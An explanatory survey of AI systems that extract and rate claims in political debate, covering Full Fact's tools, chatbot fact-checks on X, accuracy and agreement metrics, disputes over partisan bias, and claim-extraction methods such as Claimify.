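# AI systems that extract and judge claims in public debate: accuracy, political bias and effects on trust

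## What these systems do and who uses them

Automated fact-checking uses software to find factual claims in speeches, broadcasts, articles and social media posts, pick out the ones worth checking and, in some systems, rate them true or false. Fact-checking charities and newsrooms adopted it because people cannot read and listen to everything. The charity Full Fact (2026) reports that during the 2024 British general election campaign its software processed more than 136 million words in 142,909 articles, transcripts and posts, and its staff reached about 217 verdicts. Since 2025, users of the social network X have also asked chatbots for verdicts, with no professional checker involved.

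A claim is a statement that evidence could show to be true or false. Full Fact uses the working definition "the checkable part of any sentence", and much political speech has no such part. *A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims* (Arslan, Hassan and colleagues, 2020) gives examples from American presidential debates. "We need to cut the business tax rate in America" is an opinion about policy. "I was Governor of Georgia for four years" is a claim, but hardly anyone needs it checked. "When they tried to reduce taxes, he voted against that 127 times" is check-worthy, meaning that it is both checkable and important enough to check.

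### From a sentence to a verdict

A pipeline is the series of steps that turns raw speech into a flag or a verdict. In *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*, Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues (2026) describe the usual order for a long-running research competition: decide whether a claim deserves checking, look for an earlier check of the same claim, gather evidence, judge how true the claim is, and write the fact-checking article. Before these steps, a working system also has to obtain the words.

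Suppose an opposition politician tells a radio interviewer, "Since this lot took over, knife crime has doubled, and mark my words, it'll double again." This quote and the figures below are invented.

1. The software records the broadcast, along with whatever other sources the newsroom has chosen to monitor.
2. Speech recognition turns the sound into text, and another model attaches the speaker's name. A slip here ("hasn't doubled" for "has doubled") passes into every later step.
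3. Claim extraction picks out the checkable part and rewrites it for someone who missed the interview: "Knife crime in the country has doubled since the present government took office in June 2023." The phrase "this lot" has become a government, and "since" now has a date. The second half of the sentence is a prediction, which no evidence can settle yet, so the system drops it.
4. A model scores the claim for check-worthiness. The claim has a number, a period and a subject voters care about, so it scores high and the system flags it, which means only that it goes to a checker.
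5. Claim matching compares it with fact-checks already in print. Perhaps someone dealt with "stabbings are up 100 per cent under this government" last spring. If the place, the period and the measure agree, the old verdict may still apply.
6. If nothing matches, the system or the checker searches for evidence, a step called retrieval. Say police records show offences rising from 20,000 to 40,000 a year, but the police changed how they count in between, and hospital admissions for stab wounds rose by only a tenth.
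7. A person or a model weighs this and gives a verdict. "Misleading" seems right, though a checker with a different rating scale could defend "false" or "half true".
8. The newsroom or platform publishes the verdict, usually with an explanation. Full Fact also adds ClaimReview, a standard markup that describes the fact-check to other services so that it can travel beyond the charity's own site.

Few systems cover the whole chain. They differ most in where the software stops and a person takes over.

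### Origins

ClaimBuster, from the University of Texas at Arlington, was the first system aimed at check-worthiness, according to *Overview of the CLEF-2018 CheckThat! Lab* (Atanasova et al., 2018). Students, professors and journalists labelled sentences from American election debates as non-factual, unimportant or check-worthy. The developers used these labels to train a classifier, a program that learns from examples how to sort items into categories. It ranked sentences using features such as sentiment, word frequencies, parts of speech and names. The dataset that Arslan and colleagues later released covers debates from 1960 to 2016. Of the 22,281 sentences on which their coders agreed, 24% were check-worthy, 10% were unimportant claims and 66% contained no factual claim. ClaimBuster had existed since 2015, but it proved useful to working journalists when Duke University began running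 CNN transcripts through it and emailing the results to fact-checkers every day. Poynter (2018) reported that one alert gave Glenn Kessler of *The Washington Post* a claim he had missed in a transcript he had already looked at. A year later, Duke University (2019) had a live version that took television audio and found fact-checks matching the claims in it. The matching step was 65 to 80% accurate, so people still had to sort the results.

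Full Fact published a roadmap for automation in August 2016 and built its first prototypes with money from Google (*Automated Fact Checking*, 2016). One early tool could judge simple statistical claims by finding a topic, a trend and a date in a sentence and comparing them with official statistics. It could handle about 15 topics and 60 verbs such as "rising". In 2019 the charity's engineers adapted BERT, a language model released by Google, to label claims by type. By 2021 the tools detected around 100,000 potential claims a day, a thousand times more than before, according to Full Fact's *How AI helps us detect 100,000 potential claims a day* (2021). Trained classifiers need labelled examples for each new task. Large language models (LLMs), which answer questions and follow written instructions, need far fewer, and Full Fact says this made it easier to adapt its matching tool to other languages.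 LLMs also let anyone type a question under a post and get a verdict, which the classifiers of 2015 could not offer.

### Who uses them now

Full Fact AI, the charity's current set of tools, flags claims and leaves verdicts to people. It monitors newspapers, television, radio, online video, social media and Hansard, the official record of the British parliament. Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025) describes the workflow. One model, trained on 10,000 labelled articles, tags each article with topics from a list of 17. Other models label each claim's type and who made it, and score how likely it is to be worth checking. Each morning, staff see the top-scoring claims grouped by topic, and they can search the rest by speaker, party or keyword. More recently, the team has added generative models that estimate a claim's potential harm. The estimate combines how wrong the claim is,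 how believable it sounds and how likely it is to make people act, according to Nyariki's *The UK’s fact-checkers are sending their AI to help Americans cover elections* (2025).

The matching tool turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. Full Fact found that this method alone often confused different people or places. A sentence about unemployment in Wales, for example, can have a very similar vector to one about unemployment in Scotland. The engineers therefore added components that recognise names and parts of speech, and trained a small neural network to estimate how likely a match is. When someone repeats a debunked claim, the tool alerts staff, who may ask the MP or newspaper to correct it. Staff also do the research and write the articles.

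Full Fact said in February 2025 that the tools process about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday, and Nyariki reported more than 300,000 a day that November. At the start of 2025, the count of daily users was "over 40 organisations in 30 countries". Full Fact still quotes that figure, but by June 2026 it had reworded it as the total that "have" used the tools. For 2025 itself, it counts 29 organisations in 14 countries. Much of the fall probably comes from the Arab world, where more than 25 organisations that had used the tools lost access after Google cut its funding.

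Fifteen of those Arab organisations completed surveys before and after using the tools. Full Fact's *Strengthening Arab fact checking* (2026) reports that thirteen of them said the tools had significantly sped up their work, and seven said they could now check speeches live, which they could not do before. This is decent evidence that the software saves time, but it comes from the supplier's own survey, and users cannot easily report on claims the software never showed them. A newer project with the Spanish fact-checker Maldita.es extends the same approach to YouTube Shorts, TikTok and Instagram Reels. Maldita.es' *Prebunking at Scale* (2025) describes how the software processes both speech and on-screen text, then groups the claims into broader narratives so that checkers can publish warnings early.

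On X, a user can tag Grok, the chatbot made by xAI, or the bot of the AI search company Perplexity under any post and ask whether it is true. The bot replies publicly in the same conversation. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 such requests in English between February and September 2025, an average of about 7,000 a day. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, found a higher share, 17.8% of 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the second study covers every language and only the first months after Grok's integration into X, and it used an AI model to label what each user wanted. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs also found that 76.8% of users called on Grok only once and that its replies typically reached small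 audiences.

People have continued to ask Grok about posts. In 2026 the news site Indicator built a public tracker of the posts that draw the most requests, which it described in *Who gets grokked the most*. During that year's war in the Middle East, users asked Grok whether wartime images were genuine. According to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), it sometimes missed manipulated material and sometimes answered correctly, citing professional fact-checkers. The chatbot's answers can therefore include work from the older pipeline.

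AI also writes for Community Notes, X's programme in which users attach notes to posts. A note appears once human raters who usually disagree find it helpful. X admitted AI contributors in September 2025, and their share of the notes rated helpful rose from 11% in December to about 18% in early January 2026, according to Indicator's *Grok is this true?*.

### A flag and a verdict

Full Fact says it never asks its models whether a claim is true. Its stated reason, in 2025, was that the answer to "Who is claiming what in this article?" is in the text itself, while the truth of a claim depends on the world outside it. That argument is weaker for a model that can search for evidence. Another reason to separate extracting claims from judging them is that mistakes in each have different consequences.

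If the system flags the knife-crime sentence needlessly, a checker loses a few minutes. If a chatbot misjudges the sentence, it tells the public that a politician's true statement is false, or that a false one is true. Full Fact noted that in November 2025 both Grok and Google's AI overviews said fake imagery showed a real attack on a train at Huntingdon; nobody reviewed those answers before readers saw them.

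Flagging has its own risk, which is easier to overlook because checkers will catch a bad flag but can't notice a claim the tool never showed them. If a tool systematically scores one party's claims higher, that party will face more fact-checks even when every verdict is correct. Flagging can also involve some judgement of truth. Full Fact's harm estimate includes a rough judgement of how wrong a claim is, although it affects only what checkers see first.

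### Counting the errors

In a hypothetical test, human checkers rate 1,000 claims and find 100 false. An AI system then marks which of the same claims it rates false.

| | Marked false | Not marked | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claims that are false | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Claims that are not false | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all claims that are false, 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Recall is the share of false claims that the system marks, 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of claims that are not false but that the system still marks, 90 of 900, or 10%. Precision is the share of marked claims that are false, 80 of 170, or 47%. Someone who hears that the system "wrongly marks one claim in ten" may not expect it to be wrong about most of the claims it marks, but both statements describe the same table.

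Precision depends on the base rate, which here is the share of claims that are false. Suppose a system checks 1,000 claims, catching 80% of the false ones and wrongly flagging 10% of the true ones. If half the claims are false, it flags 400 correctly and 50 wrongly, for a precision of 89%. If only one in a hundred is false, it flags 8 correctly and 99 wrongly, and precision falls to about 7%. A buyer can therefore learn little about how a system will perform on ordinary political speech from its precision on a test set with many false claims. Archives of published fact-checks are probably test sets of this kind, since fact-checkers look for doubtful claims.

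Plain accuracy also misleads. The system in the table gets 890 of 1,000 claims right, or 89%, but a useless system that never marks a claim as false would get 90%. Macro F1 is meant to reveal this problem. For each category, F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either one is low. Macro F1 is the average of the categories' F1 scores, with rare categories counting as much as common ones. In the table, F1 is 0.59 for false claims and 0.94 for the rest, so macro F1 is 0.76. The useless system scores 0 on false claims and 0.95 on the rest, for a macro F1 of 0.47. Struß and colleagues use macro F1 to score verdicts in their competition.

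The same arithmetic applies to flagging sentences as worth checking. About a quarter of sentences in presidential debates qualify. The share is presumably much smaller across a whole day's news and social media, where a false positive rate of 10% on a third of a million sentences would produce roughly 30,000 needless flags. Ranking the claims and showing only the top few spares checkers from reviewing all of these. But they then never see most of what the system passed over, so measuring recall requires someone to label a sample of the rest. All these figures depend on the rows of the table, where people have already decided which claims are false.

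## Choosing the human judgements to measure them against

An accuracy figure for one of these systems measures how closely its verdicts match human ratings. If a checker rated a claim about knife crime "misleading" and the system answers "half true", the scoring program counts an error, even if another checker would also have chosen "half true". Checkers disagree quite often. In Renault, Mosleh and Rand's study of Grok and Perplexity, they agreed with one another 64% of the time.

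Suppose two equally careful checkers agree on 75% of a set of claims. A system that matches one of them 75% of the time does as well as the other checker. If it matches the same checker 95% of the time, it has probably learned that checker's habits along with the facts, and it might score much lower against the other's ratings. A buyer who sees only "75% accurate" can't tell whether the system is poor or the claims were hard to rate.

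### Agreement beyond chance

The agreement rate is the share of items to which two people give the same rating. It is easy to understand but can make the raters seem more reliable than they are. In this invented example, two checkers rate the same 100 claims.

| | B: false | B: not false | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A: false | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A: not false | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

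They agree on 90 claims. But each calls only one claim in ten false, so they would agree on most of the set even if they rated at random in those proportions. Both would choose "false" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time and "not false" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, which makes 82% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room the checkers fill:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

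Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If half the claims were false and the checkers again differed on ten, five each way, the agreement rate would still be 90%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80.

Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement instead: α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance). For the table, alpha is 0.45. It can handle more than two raters and missing ratings. On an ordered scale, it can also count "false" against "mostly false" as a smaller disagreement than "false" against "true".

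Both measures can be misleading when a category is rare. Nieminen and Sankari (2021), in *Checking PolitiFact's Fact-Checks*, tested whether fact-checks dealt with uncheckable claims, and both coded about 170 of them. They agreed on all but one fact-check about whether the claim concerned moral or aesthetic values, yet alpha was zero because the only claim either of them put in that category was one the other classed as an opinion. An auditor should therefore ask for the agreement rate and the number of items in each category as well as the coefficient.

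### How far professional fact-checkers agree

Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, collected 22,349 articles that two American organisations, Snopes and PolitiFact, published between January 2016 and August 2022. Snopes specialises in internet rumours, while PolitiFact rates political statements on a six-step scale from True to Pants on Fire. Software matched 749 Snopes claims with PolitiFact articles about the same claim. The ratings agreed in 521 of these pairs, or 69.6%.

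The researchers then read the other 228. In 98 pairs, the ratings differed because the sites use different scales. Snopes has labels such as Satire and Miscaptioned that PolitiFact lacks. In 59, the two sites had focused on different parts of the claim. Both found, for example, that members of Congress had not given themselves a 21% pay rise, but PolitiFact softened its rating to Mostly False because their office budgets had gone up. Another 57 pairs were about different claims. In 13 more, the ratings differed because the sites had checked the claim at different times. Snopes rated a rumour about the rapper DMX and a Covid vaccine Unproven, for example, and PolitiFact rated it False three days later. That left one real conflict, over whether the Republican politician Ben Carson had said that illegal immigrants caught voting should lose their citizenship. Carson had written "anyone", and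 the sites disagreed about whom he meant.

One conflict in 749 is reassuring about the checkers' grasp of the facts, but it is less helpful for judging a machine, because Lee and colleagues made allowances by hand that automated scoring leaves out. An AI system that gave the same ratings as Snopes would score about 70% against PolitiFact's. Merging the ratings into true and false would raise that only to 74%.

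The software's matching may also be unreliable. On test data, a quarter of the pairs it matched were not real matches. At that rate, about 187 of the 749 pairs would be mismatches, but the researchers caught only 57 because they read only the pairs with different ratings. Two different rumours that were both rated false would have counted as agreement.

Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion after comparing how PolitiFact and *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker rated statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential race. Only about one statement in ten had ratings from both. Of those 77 statements, 49 got the same rating on a five-point scale, with a kappa of 0.47, according to The Washington Stand, a conservative outlet. The two organisations agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in the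 range of "Half True" or "Mostly False".

An early draft of Lim's paper reported "completely opposite" ratings for 14 of 70 statements, which led to headlines about fact-checkers being unable to agree on what was true. Poynter (2017) checked the tables and found no completely opposite ratings. Lim had split each five-point scale into two categories, which put neighbouring ratings, such as PolitiFact's Mostly False and the *Post*'s Two Pinocchios, in opposite categories. Converting graded ratings into true and false labels to train or test a model will create the same problem.

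Lim's results and those of Lee and colleagues differ less than their conclusions suggest. Both studies found that fact-checkers gave identical ratings to roughly two-thirds of the claims that more than one of them had checked. Lim counted the differing ratings as disagreement, while Lee and colleagues explained most of theirs away. The claims in Lim's study were probably also harder to rate, because candidates have more reason to be vague than people who write viral hoaxes.

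Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, also found more agreement on whether statements were false than on how false they were. They studied statements Donald Trump made as president. The severity ratings that PolitiFact and the *Post* gave to 109 statements had a correlation of only 0.45, where 1 would be a perfect match. But of 64 statements that PolitiFact rated True or Mostly True, only one appeared in the *Post*'s database of false and misleading claims. The researchers describe agreement on basic truth as nearly complete. That slightly overstates the evidence, because the database contained no true ratings. If the *Post* had checked one of PolitiFact's "false" statements and decided it was true, the statement would have been absent from the database, just like one the *Post* never checked.

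Published fact-checks probably overstate how often checkers agree, because each organisation can skip claims it can't settle and can read the other's work (PolitiFact cited Snopes in its article on DMX). *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) avoided this by giving three professional checkers the same 207 articles, which Facebook's algorithms had picked out for checking. This is closer to how an automated pipeline works, since it has to judge whatever it is given. All three checkers put an article in the same category only 49.3% of the time, and for 8.7% of articles each chose a different category. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.38. The checkers also scored each article's accuracy on a numerical scale, and these scores had an average correlation of 0.69 for non-political articles and 0.56 for political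 ones.

In the same experiment, Allen and colleagues asked ordinary Americans to rate the articles from their headlines and opening lines. They then used the average rating from politically balanced groups of 26 to predict whether most of the checkers had rated an article true. These predictions were right 82.6% of the time when the checkers had been unanimous and 74.2% when they had split. Unreliable labels may not explain the whole gap, since the split articles may also have been harder to judge. Still, a supplier could add several percentage points to a system's score by testing it only on claims that checkers agree about.

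### Whose claims get checked

Fact-checkers could agree on every rating and still choose their claims unfairly. Greene, Pisharody and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans*, counted how often PolitiFact checked each member of Congress from 2018 to 2021, including the majority it never checked. A fifth of the members accounted for 90% of the checks. PolitiFact checked Senator Bernie Sanders more often than all the members from 22 states combined.

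The researchers then estimated the effect of party while controlling for factors including leadership posts, news coverage, Facebook activity and the quality of the news sites that members linked to. Leaders, including recent presidential candidates, got about two extra checks a year. Republicans got 0.03 more checks a year than Democrats, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.16. The average member got only 0.38 checks a year, so a modest gap could still exist, but the researchers found no evidence of one. The result covers one organisation and excludes presidents and governors.

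PolitiFact's focus on famous people is itself a problem for systems built on its archive. Greene and colleagues warn that such a system may do badly on the claims of less prominent politicians if those claims differ in kind. There may be even fewer fact-checks to learn from outside Washington, because the national fact-checking groups only sometimes cover state and local races. Duke Reporters' Lab's *Vast gaps in fact-checking across the U.S. allow politicians to elude scrutiny* found large gaps in coverage of the 2022 election.

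Many conservatives complain instead that PolitiFact rates Republicans more harshly. Graham (2026) counted PolitiFact's ratings of elected and appointed officials in *PolitiFact TILTS Dramatically Against Trump and Republicans In Its 'Fact Checking'*, an article for NewsBusters, a site run by the conservative Media Research Center. Between January and August 2025, PolitiFact checked Democrats 37 times and rated them Mostly False or worse in 14 of those checks (37.8%). Graham attributes the partisan pattern of the ratings to a liberal agenda. Greene and colleagues cite an earlier count, by Ostermeier in 2011, in which PolitiFact rated Republican statements false at three times the rate of Democratic ones.

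A count like this can show that the published record is lopsided, which matters because readers see that record and a classifier trained on it may come to associate one party's vocabulary with falsehood. But the count can't show the cause. Suppose a site rates 60 of 100 Republican statements false and 30 of 100 Democratic ones. Republicans may have said more false things, or the checkers may instead have picked the wildest Republican statements and more ordinary Democratic ones, or graded equally accurate statements differently. Nor can we assume that the two parties are equally accurate, since conservatives share most of the links to unreliable news sites, according to research that Greene and colleagues cite. Greene and colleagues' own finding doesn't answer Graham, because they measured how often PolitiFact checks each party, not whether its ratings are fair. Testing fairness requires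 statements from both parties that someone other than PolitiFact has judged to be similarly accurate.

### The argument that rating is subjective

Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, argue that better procedures would not solve the problem, because checking political claims involves choices that the facts can't settle. A checker would face several such choices in judging the invented politician's remark that knife crime has doubled under "this lot" and will double again.

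The checker has to select the remark from everything politicians said that day, and a series of such choices can make one politician look more dishonest than another. The checker also has to split the remark, because it contains a statistic, a prediction and a hint that the government is to blame. If one rating of "half true" covers all three, readers may think each part is half true. The checker must then decide which background facts count. Police records and hospital admissions support different conclusions, and politicians can reasonably argue about which to use. Causes are even harder to verify. Uscinski and Butler found checkers rating even predictions, and they argue that fact-checkers treat political disputes as if the facts were unambiguous.

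Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that the two critics had generalised too far and had not measured how common these faults were. Amazeen's own study found fact-checkers highly consistent. Amazeen also argued that selection matters less because a fact-check is meant to inform people about a particular claim, and readers should not use the archive to rank people by how often they lie. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)*, answered that shared political bias could explain the checkers' agreement as easily as shared access to the truth.

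Uscinski is right that raters with the same bias will have a high kappa, because kappa only measures whether they agree. According to Poynter, Amazeen's earlier work on political advertisements also treated all grades of inaccuracy as the same, which removes the middle of the scale, where Lim found most of the disagreement. But shared bias is an unconvincing explanation for many agreements. For example, anyone of any political view who looked up congressional salaries would have found that they had not changed since 2009.

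The experiment by Allen and colleagues partly tests whether a liberal outlook drives most of the professionals' ratings. Politically balanced groups matched the professionals about as well as the professionals matched one another, including on political articles, which would be surprising if it did. However, people who preferred the Democratic Party agreed with the checkers more than others did, and either side of the argument could cite that result.

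Nieminen and Sankari measured how common two of the faults described by Uscinski and Butler were. Of 846 PolitiFact checks from 2007 to 2019, 279 (33%) put several claims under one rating and 92 (11%) rated something uncheckable, such as a prediction or a vague statement. Both faults were therefore common, although more than half of the checks had neither. Someone preparing a test set can fix much of this by splitting compound claims and removing predictions before anyone rates them. The choice of background facts is harder to fix, and the best available remedy is to specify that choice in the claim ("offences recorded by police have doubled") so that every rater, human or machine, answers the same question.

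### Building the test set

At least three checkers should rate each claim, working separately before they discuss it. If that costs too much, they can do this for a random sample of claims. The system's owner can then compare the system's agreement with each checker to the checkers' agreement with one another, which is more informative than an accuracy figure alone.

The panel should be politically mixed, and the data should record each rater's leanings, mainly so that an auditor can see whether conservative and liberal raters repeatedly disagree on the same subjects. A mixed panel can still be wrong, since people of all parties can share a mistake. The balanced groups in Allen and colleagues' experiment cost little and did well, but they saw only headlines and opening lines. For a test set that will decide whether a newsroom buys a system, it seems better to use a politically mixed panel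 of people who research the claims.

The dataset should keep every professional's rating of each claim. A majority vote turns "false, false, misleading" into "false", and a system that answers "misleading" then gets no credit for agreeing with one of the professionals. Keeping all three ratings also lets an evaluator report results separately for unanimous and divided claims, which is useful because errors on unanimous claims are much more worrying.

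Raters also need an "unclear" option. When the four researchers in the Trump study checked ten statements themselves, they all agreed on eight, but on the other two, one of them thought the evidence too ambiguous for a "false" rating. Forcing a choice would have hidden that doubt. A commentary from AEI, an American think tank, argues that admitting a claim can't be tested gives a fact-checker more credibility than forcing a verdict. But a system can avoid errors by calling every hard claim unclear, so its score should come with the share of claims it declined to judge and the share that people found unclear. Each rating also needs a date, because the evidence can change. Snopes and PolitiFact may both have been right about the DMX rumour when Snopes rated it Unproven on 9 April 2021 and PolitiFact rated it False on 12 April.

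## Extracting claims from speech and text

A test set can use claims that someone has already written out clearly, but a working system has to write the claims itself from a recording or a page of text. If it misstates a claim, a checker can research that version perfectly and still publish a verdict on something nobody said.

### Transcription

Developers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate, which is the number of words the software replaced, dropped or added, divided by the number of words spoken. The rate depends heavily on the recording. OpenAI's Whisper model has a rate of about 2.5% on clean audiobook readings, according to *When Misinformation Speaks and Converses* (Chun, Zhang and Lee, 2026). On podcasts, Setty and Becker measured 15% for the largest version they tried and 25% for the smallest (*Annotation Tool and Dataset for Fact-Checking Podcasts*, 2025).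 Part of the reason is that these systems do worse on spontaneous speech than on planned speech, which Wormald and Harrington describe as a consistent pattern (*Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition performance*, 2026). A politician's scripted speech will probably be transcribed more accurately than the same politician's radio interview.

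The word error rate counts every word equally, although a wrong name does far more damage than a missing "um". In *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system*, Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) studied thirteen men with non-standard British accents and found that errors made up about 10% of the transcribed text. The most common errors were substitutions, often of verbs and proper nouns, and the wrong word usually sounded like the right one. Such errors are hard to spot because the sentence still reads well, as when a transcript has "fifteen thousand" where the speaker said "fifty thousand". According to Chun and colleagues, the software's confidence scores don't reliably identify its mistakes, so someone should listen to the clip behind each claim before publishing a verdict. Listening also catches sarcasm, which reads as sincere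 in a transcript.

All thirteen men had non-standard accents, so the study can't show how much of the error the accents caused. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) compared seven systems on American speech. With non-standard accents, average word error rates ranged from 17% for Adobe's software to 31% for Google Meet's. The effect of an accent depended on the software. On one video, Whisper's rate was 30% with a non-standard accent and 15% with a standard one, while Google Meet did slightly worse on the standard accent (39% against 34%). Differences between men and women look smaller. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026), which tested models that turn speech into phonetic symbols, found no consistent gap in three datasets. A newsroom should test its software on the politicians it will monitor, because a party whose leading figures share a regional accent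 could otherwise have more of its claims garbled or lost.

### Who said it

Diarisation identifies who spoke when. *LiveFC* (V and Setty, 2024) describes a system that does this for live debates. Every half-second, the software analyses the last five seconds of audio and compares each voice with those it has already stored. A voice that differs from all of them by more than a set threshold counts as a new speaker. If the threshold is too low, the software counts a politician who starts shouting as a new speaker, and if it is too high, the software merges two similar voices. The system then uses timestamps to match speakers to words, so it can attribute an interruption to the wrong person. Chun and colleagues name misattribution among the risks they did not measure, and a newsroom would have to measure it on its own recordings.

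Even with perfect diarisation, a system can attribute a claim to the person who was rebutting it. Suppose a minister says, "My opponent keeps telling you we closed forty libraries. We closed two." A system that works sentence by sentence may extract "The government closed forty libraries" and attribute it to the minister, because the minister spoke those words. The checker then rates the minister's supposed claim false, even though the minister gave the correct number.

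A common pattern in speech makes this mistake more likely. *Extracting Implicitly Asserted Propositions in Argumentation* (2020) points out that when people report someone else's words in an argument, the reported content is usually their main point, as when a speaker cites scientists for a statistic. Software that discards "scientists say" will therefore often be right, but it will also discard "my opponent keeps telling you" and attribute the opponent's claim to the speaker. *NewsClaims* (2021) tested whether models could name the person behind a claim reported in a news article. They did much worse than people, and performed adequately only when the name was in the same sentence as the claim. Today's LLMs can read the whole exchange and should do better. An auditor can test this with little effort by collecting a few dozen rebuttals from old debates and checking whom the system names as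 the source of each claim. It also helps to record the speaker and the person who asserts the claim in separate fields, and to show checkers the sentences before and after the claim.

### Sentences, facts and opinions

Speech has no punctuation, so speech recognition software predicts where it belongs, and another program splits the transcript at those marks. Claims are harder to extract from conversation, because speakers often build a claim together. If an interviewer asks how many homes the council built last year and the mayor answers "four thousand", neither sentence contains the full claim.

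*ViClaim* (Giedemann, von Däniken and colleagues, 2025) labels whole sentences, because trained annotators agreed poorly when they marked the exact words of each claim regardless of sentence boundaries (Krippendorff's alpha below 0.2). The dataset has 17,116 sentences from 1,798 YouTube Shorts in English, German and Spanish. Five of the six topics are political, and the sixth is the video game League of Legends. Four annotators labelled each sentence as a check-worthy fact, another kind of fact, an opinion, or any combination of these. Agreement was still only moderate, with an alpha between 0.42 and 0.52, partly because speakers mix fact and opinion in the same sentence. For example, "These politicians will lie to your face and make millions" carries both the check-worthy and the opinion label.

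The best model's F1 was 0.90 for check-worthy facts, 0.84 for opinions and 0.78 for other facts, an average of 0.84. When the researchers trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, the average fell to between 0.75 and 0.80 for the political topics and to 0.72 for League of Legends. The paper's abstract gives "up to 0.896" as the average across labels, but that figure matches the score for check-worthy facts alone, and using it as the baseline would make the drop on some unseen topics look roughly twice as large. The drop from 0.84 matters to newsrooms because a model won't have been trained on claims about a new war or scandal.

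A change of medium can reduce a model's accuracy more than a change of topic. In *Less Can be More*, Bell (2025) trained models to separate claims from other sentences, using American political speeches and debates along with claims from published fact-checks. The best model, a version of BERT, had an F1 of 0.91 on sentences from the same sources and 0.77 on tweets. Even 0.77 overstates how well it could pick out claims in tweets, because it called almost every tweet a claim. Since 63% of the tweets were claims, a program that always answered "claim" would have scored the same. The 0.91 may be inflated too, because every sentence from the fact-checks was a claim, so the model could have learned to recognise how fact-checkers write.

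Podcasts pose another difficulty because they contain few claims worth checking. Setty and Becker transcribed 531 episodes in English, Norwegian and German and had people label 1,960 utterances from a handful of them. Only 300 were check-worthy. GPT-4's F1 on the check-worthy utterances was 0.57, and a smaller model trained for the task scored 0.45. The test set had only 24 such utterances, so either figure could easily be off by a lot. The paper also gives scores weighted by the size of each category, 0.86 and 0.85, but these mostly reflect success at recognising greetings, adverts and chat rather than at finding claims worth checking.

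### Restoring context with Claimify

To make a sentence such as "They cut it by a third" checkable, the system has to replace "they" and "it" and add a date, and every replacement is a guess. Many systems tell an LLM to resolve all the references, so it produces a name even when the text doesn't support one.

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) introduces Claimify, a Microsoft Research method built to check long chatbot answers. It is designed to extract nothing when the text leaves the meaning open. Claimify takes a question and its answer, splits the answer into sentences, and gives an LLM each sentence with some of the surrounding ones. Each sentence then goes through three stages.

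1. **Selection.** The LLM decides whether the sentence contains anything verifiable. It can drop the sentence, keep it whole or keep only the verifiable part. From a sentence about a neutron star spinning at "mind blowing speeds — up to 600 rotations per second", it removes "mind blowing" and keeps the number.
2. **Disambiguation.** The LLM looks for words that could refer to several things ("they", "the policy", "next year") and for grammar that allows several readings. It then judges whether a group of readers would probably agree on one reading, given the context. If so, it rewrites the sentence to make that reading explicit. If not, Claimify labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts nothing from it, even if other parts are clear.
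3. **Decomposition.** The LLM splits what remains into claims that each make sense alone. It puts inferred context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so that a reviewer can see which words came from the model.

The researchers tested Claimify on BingCheck, a set of 396 answers by Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. Three annotators labelled the 6,490 sentences in these answers and found a factual claim in 63% of them. Claimify rejected 3.2% of the sentences as ambiguous when it used GPT-4o as the underlying model, and 2.4% and 5.4% when it used two other models.

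The evaluation tests the extracted claims in three ways. The entailment test checks whether a claim must be true if the source text is true, so it would catch the misattribution in the example of the minister and the libraries. The coverage test checks whether the claims include everything verifiable in a sentence and nothing else. For "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", a good extraction includes the numbers of stars and stripes but leaves out "iconic".

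The third measure is whether a claim has lost context that matters. An LLM writes the fullest possible version of the claim, searches the web for evidence on both versions, and compares the verdicts. The claim fails if the added context would change the verdict, or if the evidence for the short version is about something else. The researchers' example is "Miller has been described as an architect", taken from a sentence describing Donald Trump's adviser Stephen Miller as the architect of Trump's immigration policies. A search could find a John Miller who designs buildings, and the system would then judge the claim true using evidence about the wrong man.

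The results below compare Claimify with three earlier extraction methods, VeriScore, SAFE and DnD, all using GPT-4o.

| Method | Claims entailed by the source | Coverage (macro F1) | Claims that kept their context |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 0.84 | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 0.63 | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 0.57 | 78.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 0.56 | 78.4% |

Claimify clearly leads on coverage, though it still missed about one verifiable detail in eight. It leads on context by only about two percentage points, and a fifth of its claims failed the context test. In 11.5% of cases, the missing context changed the verdict.

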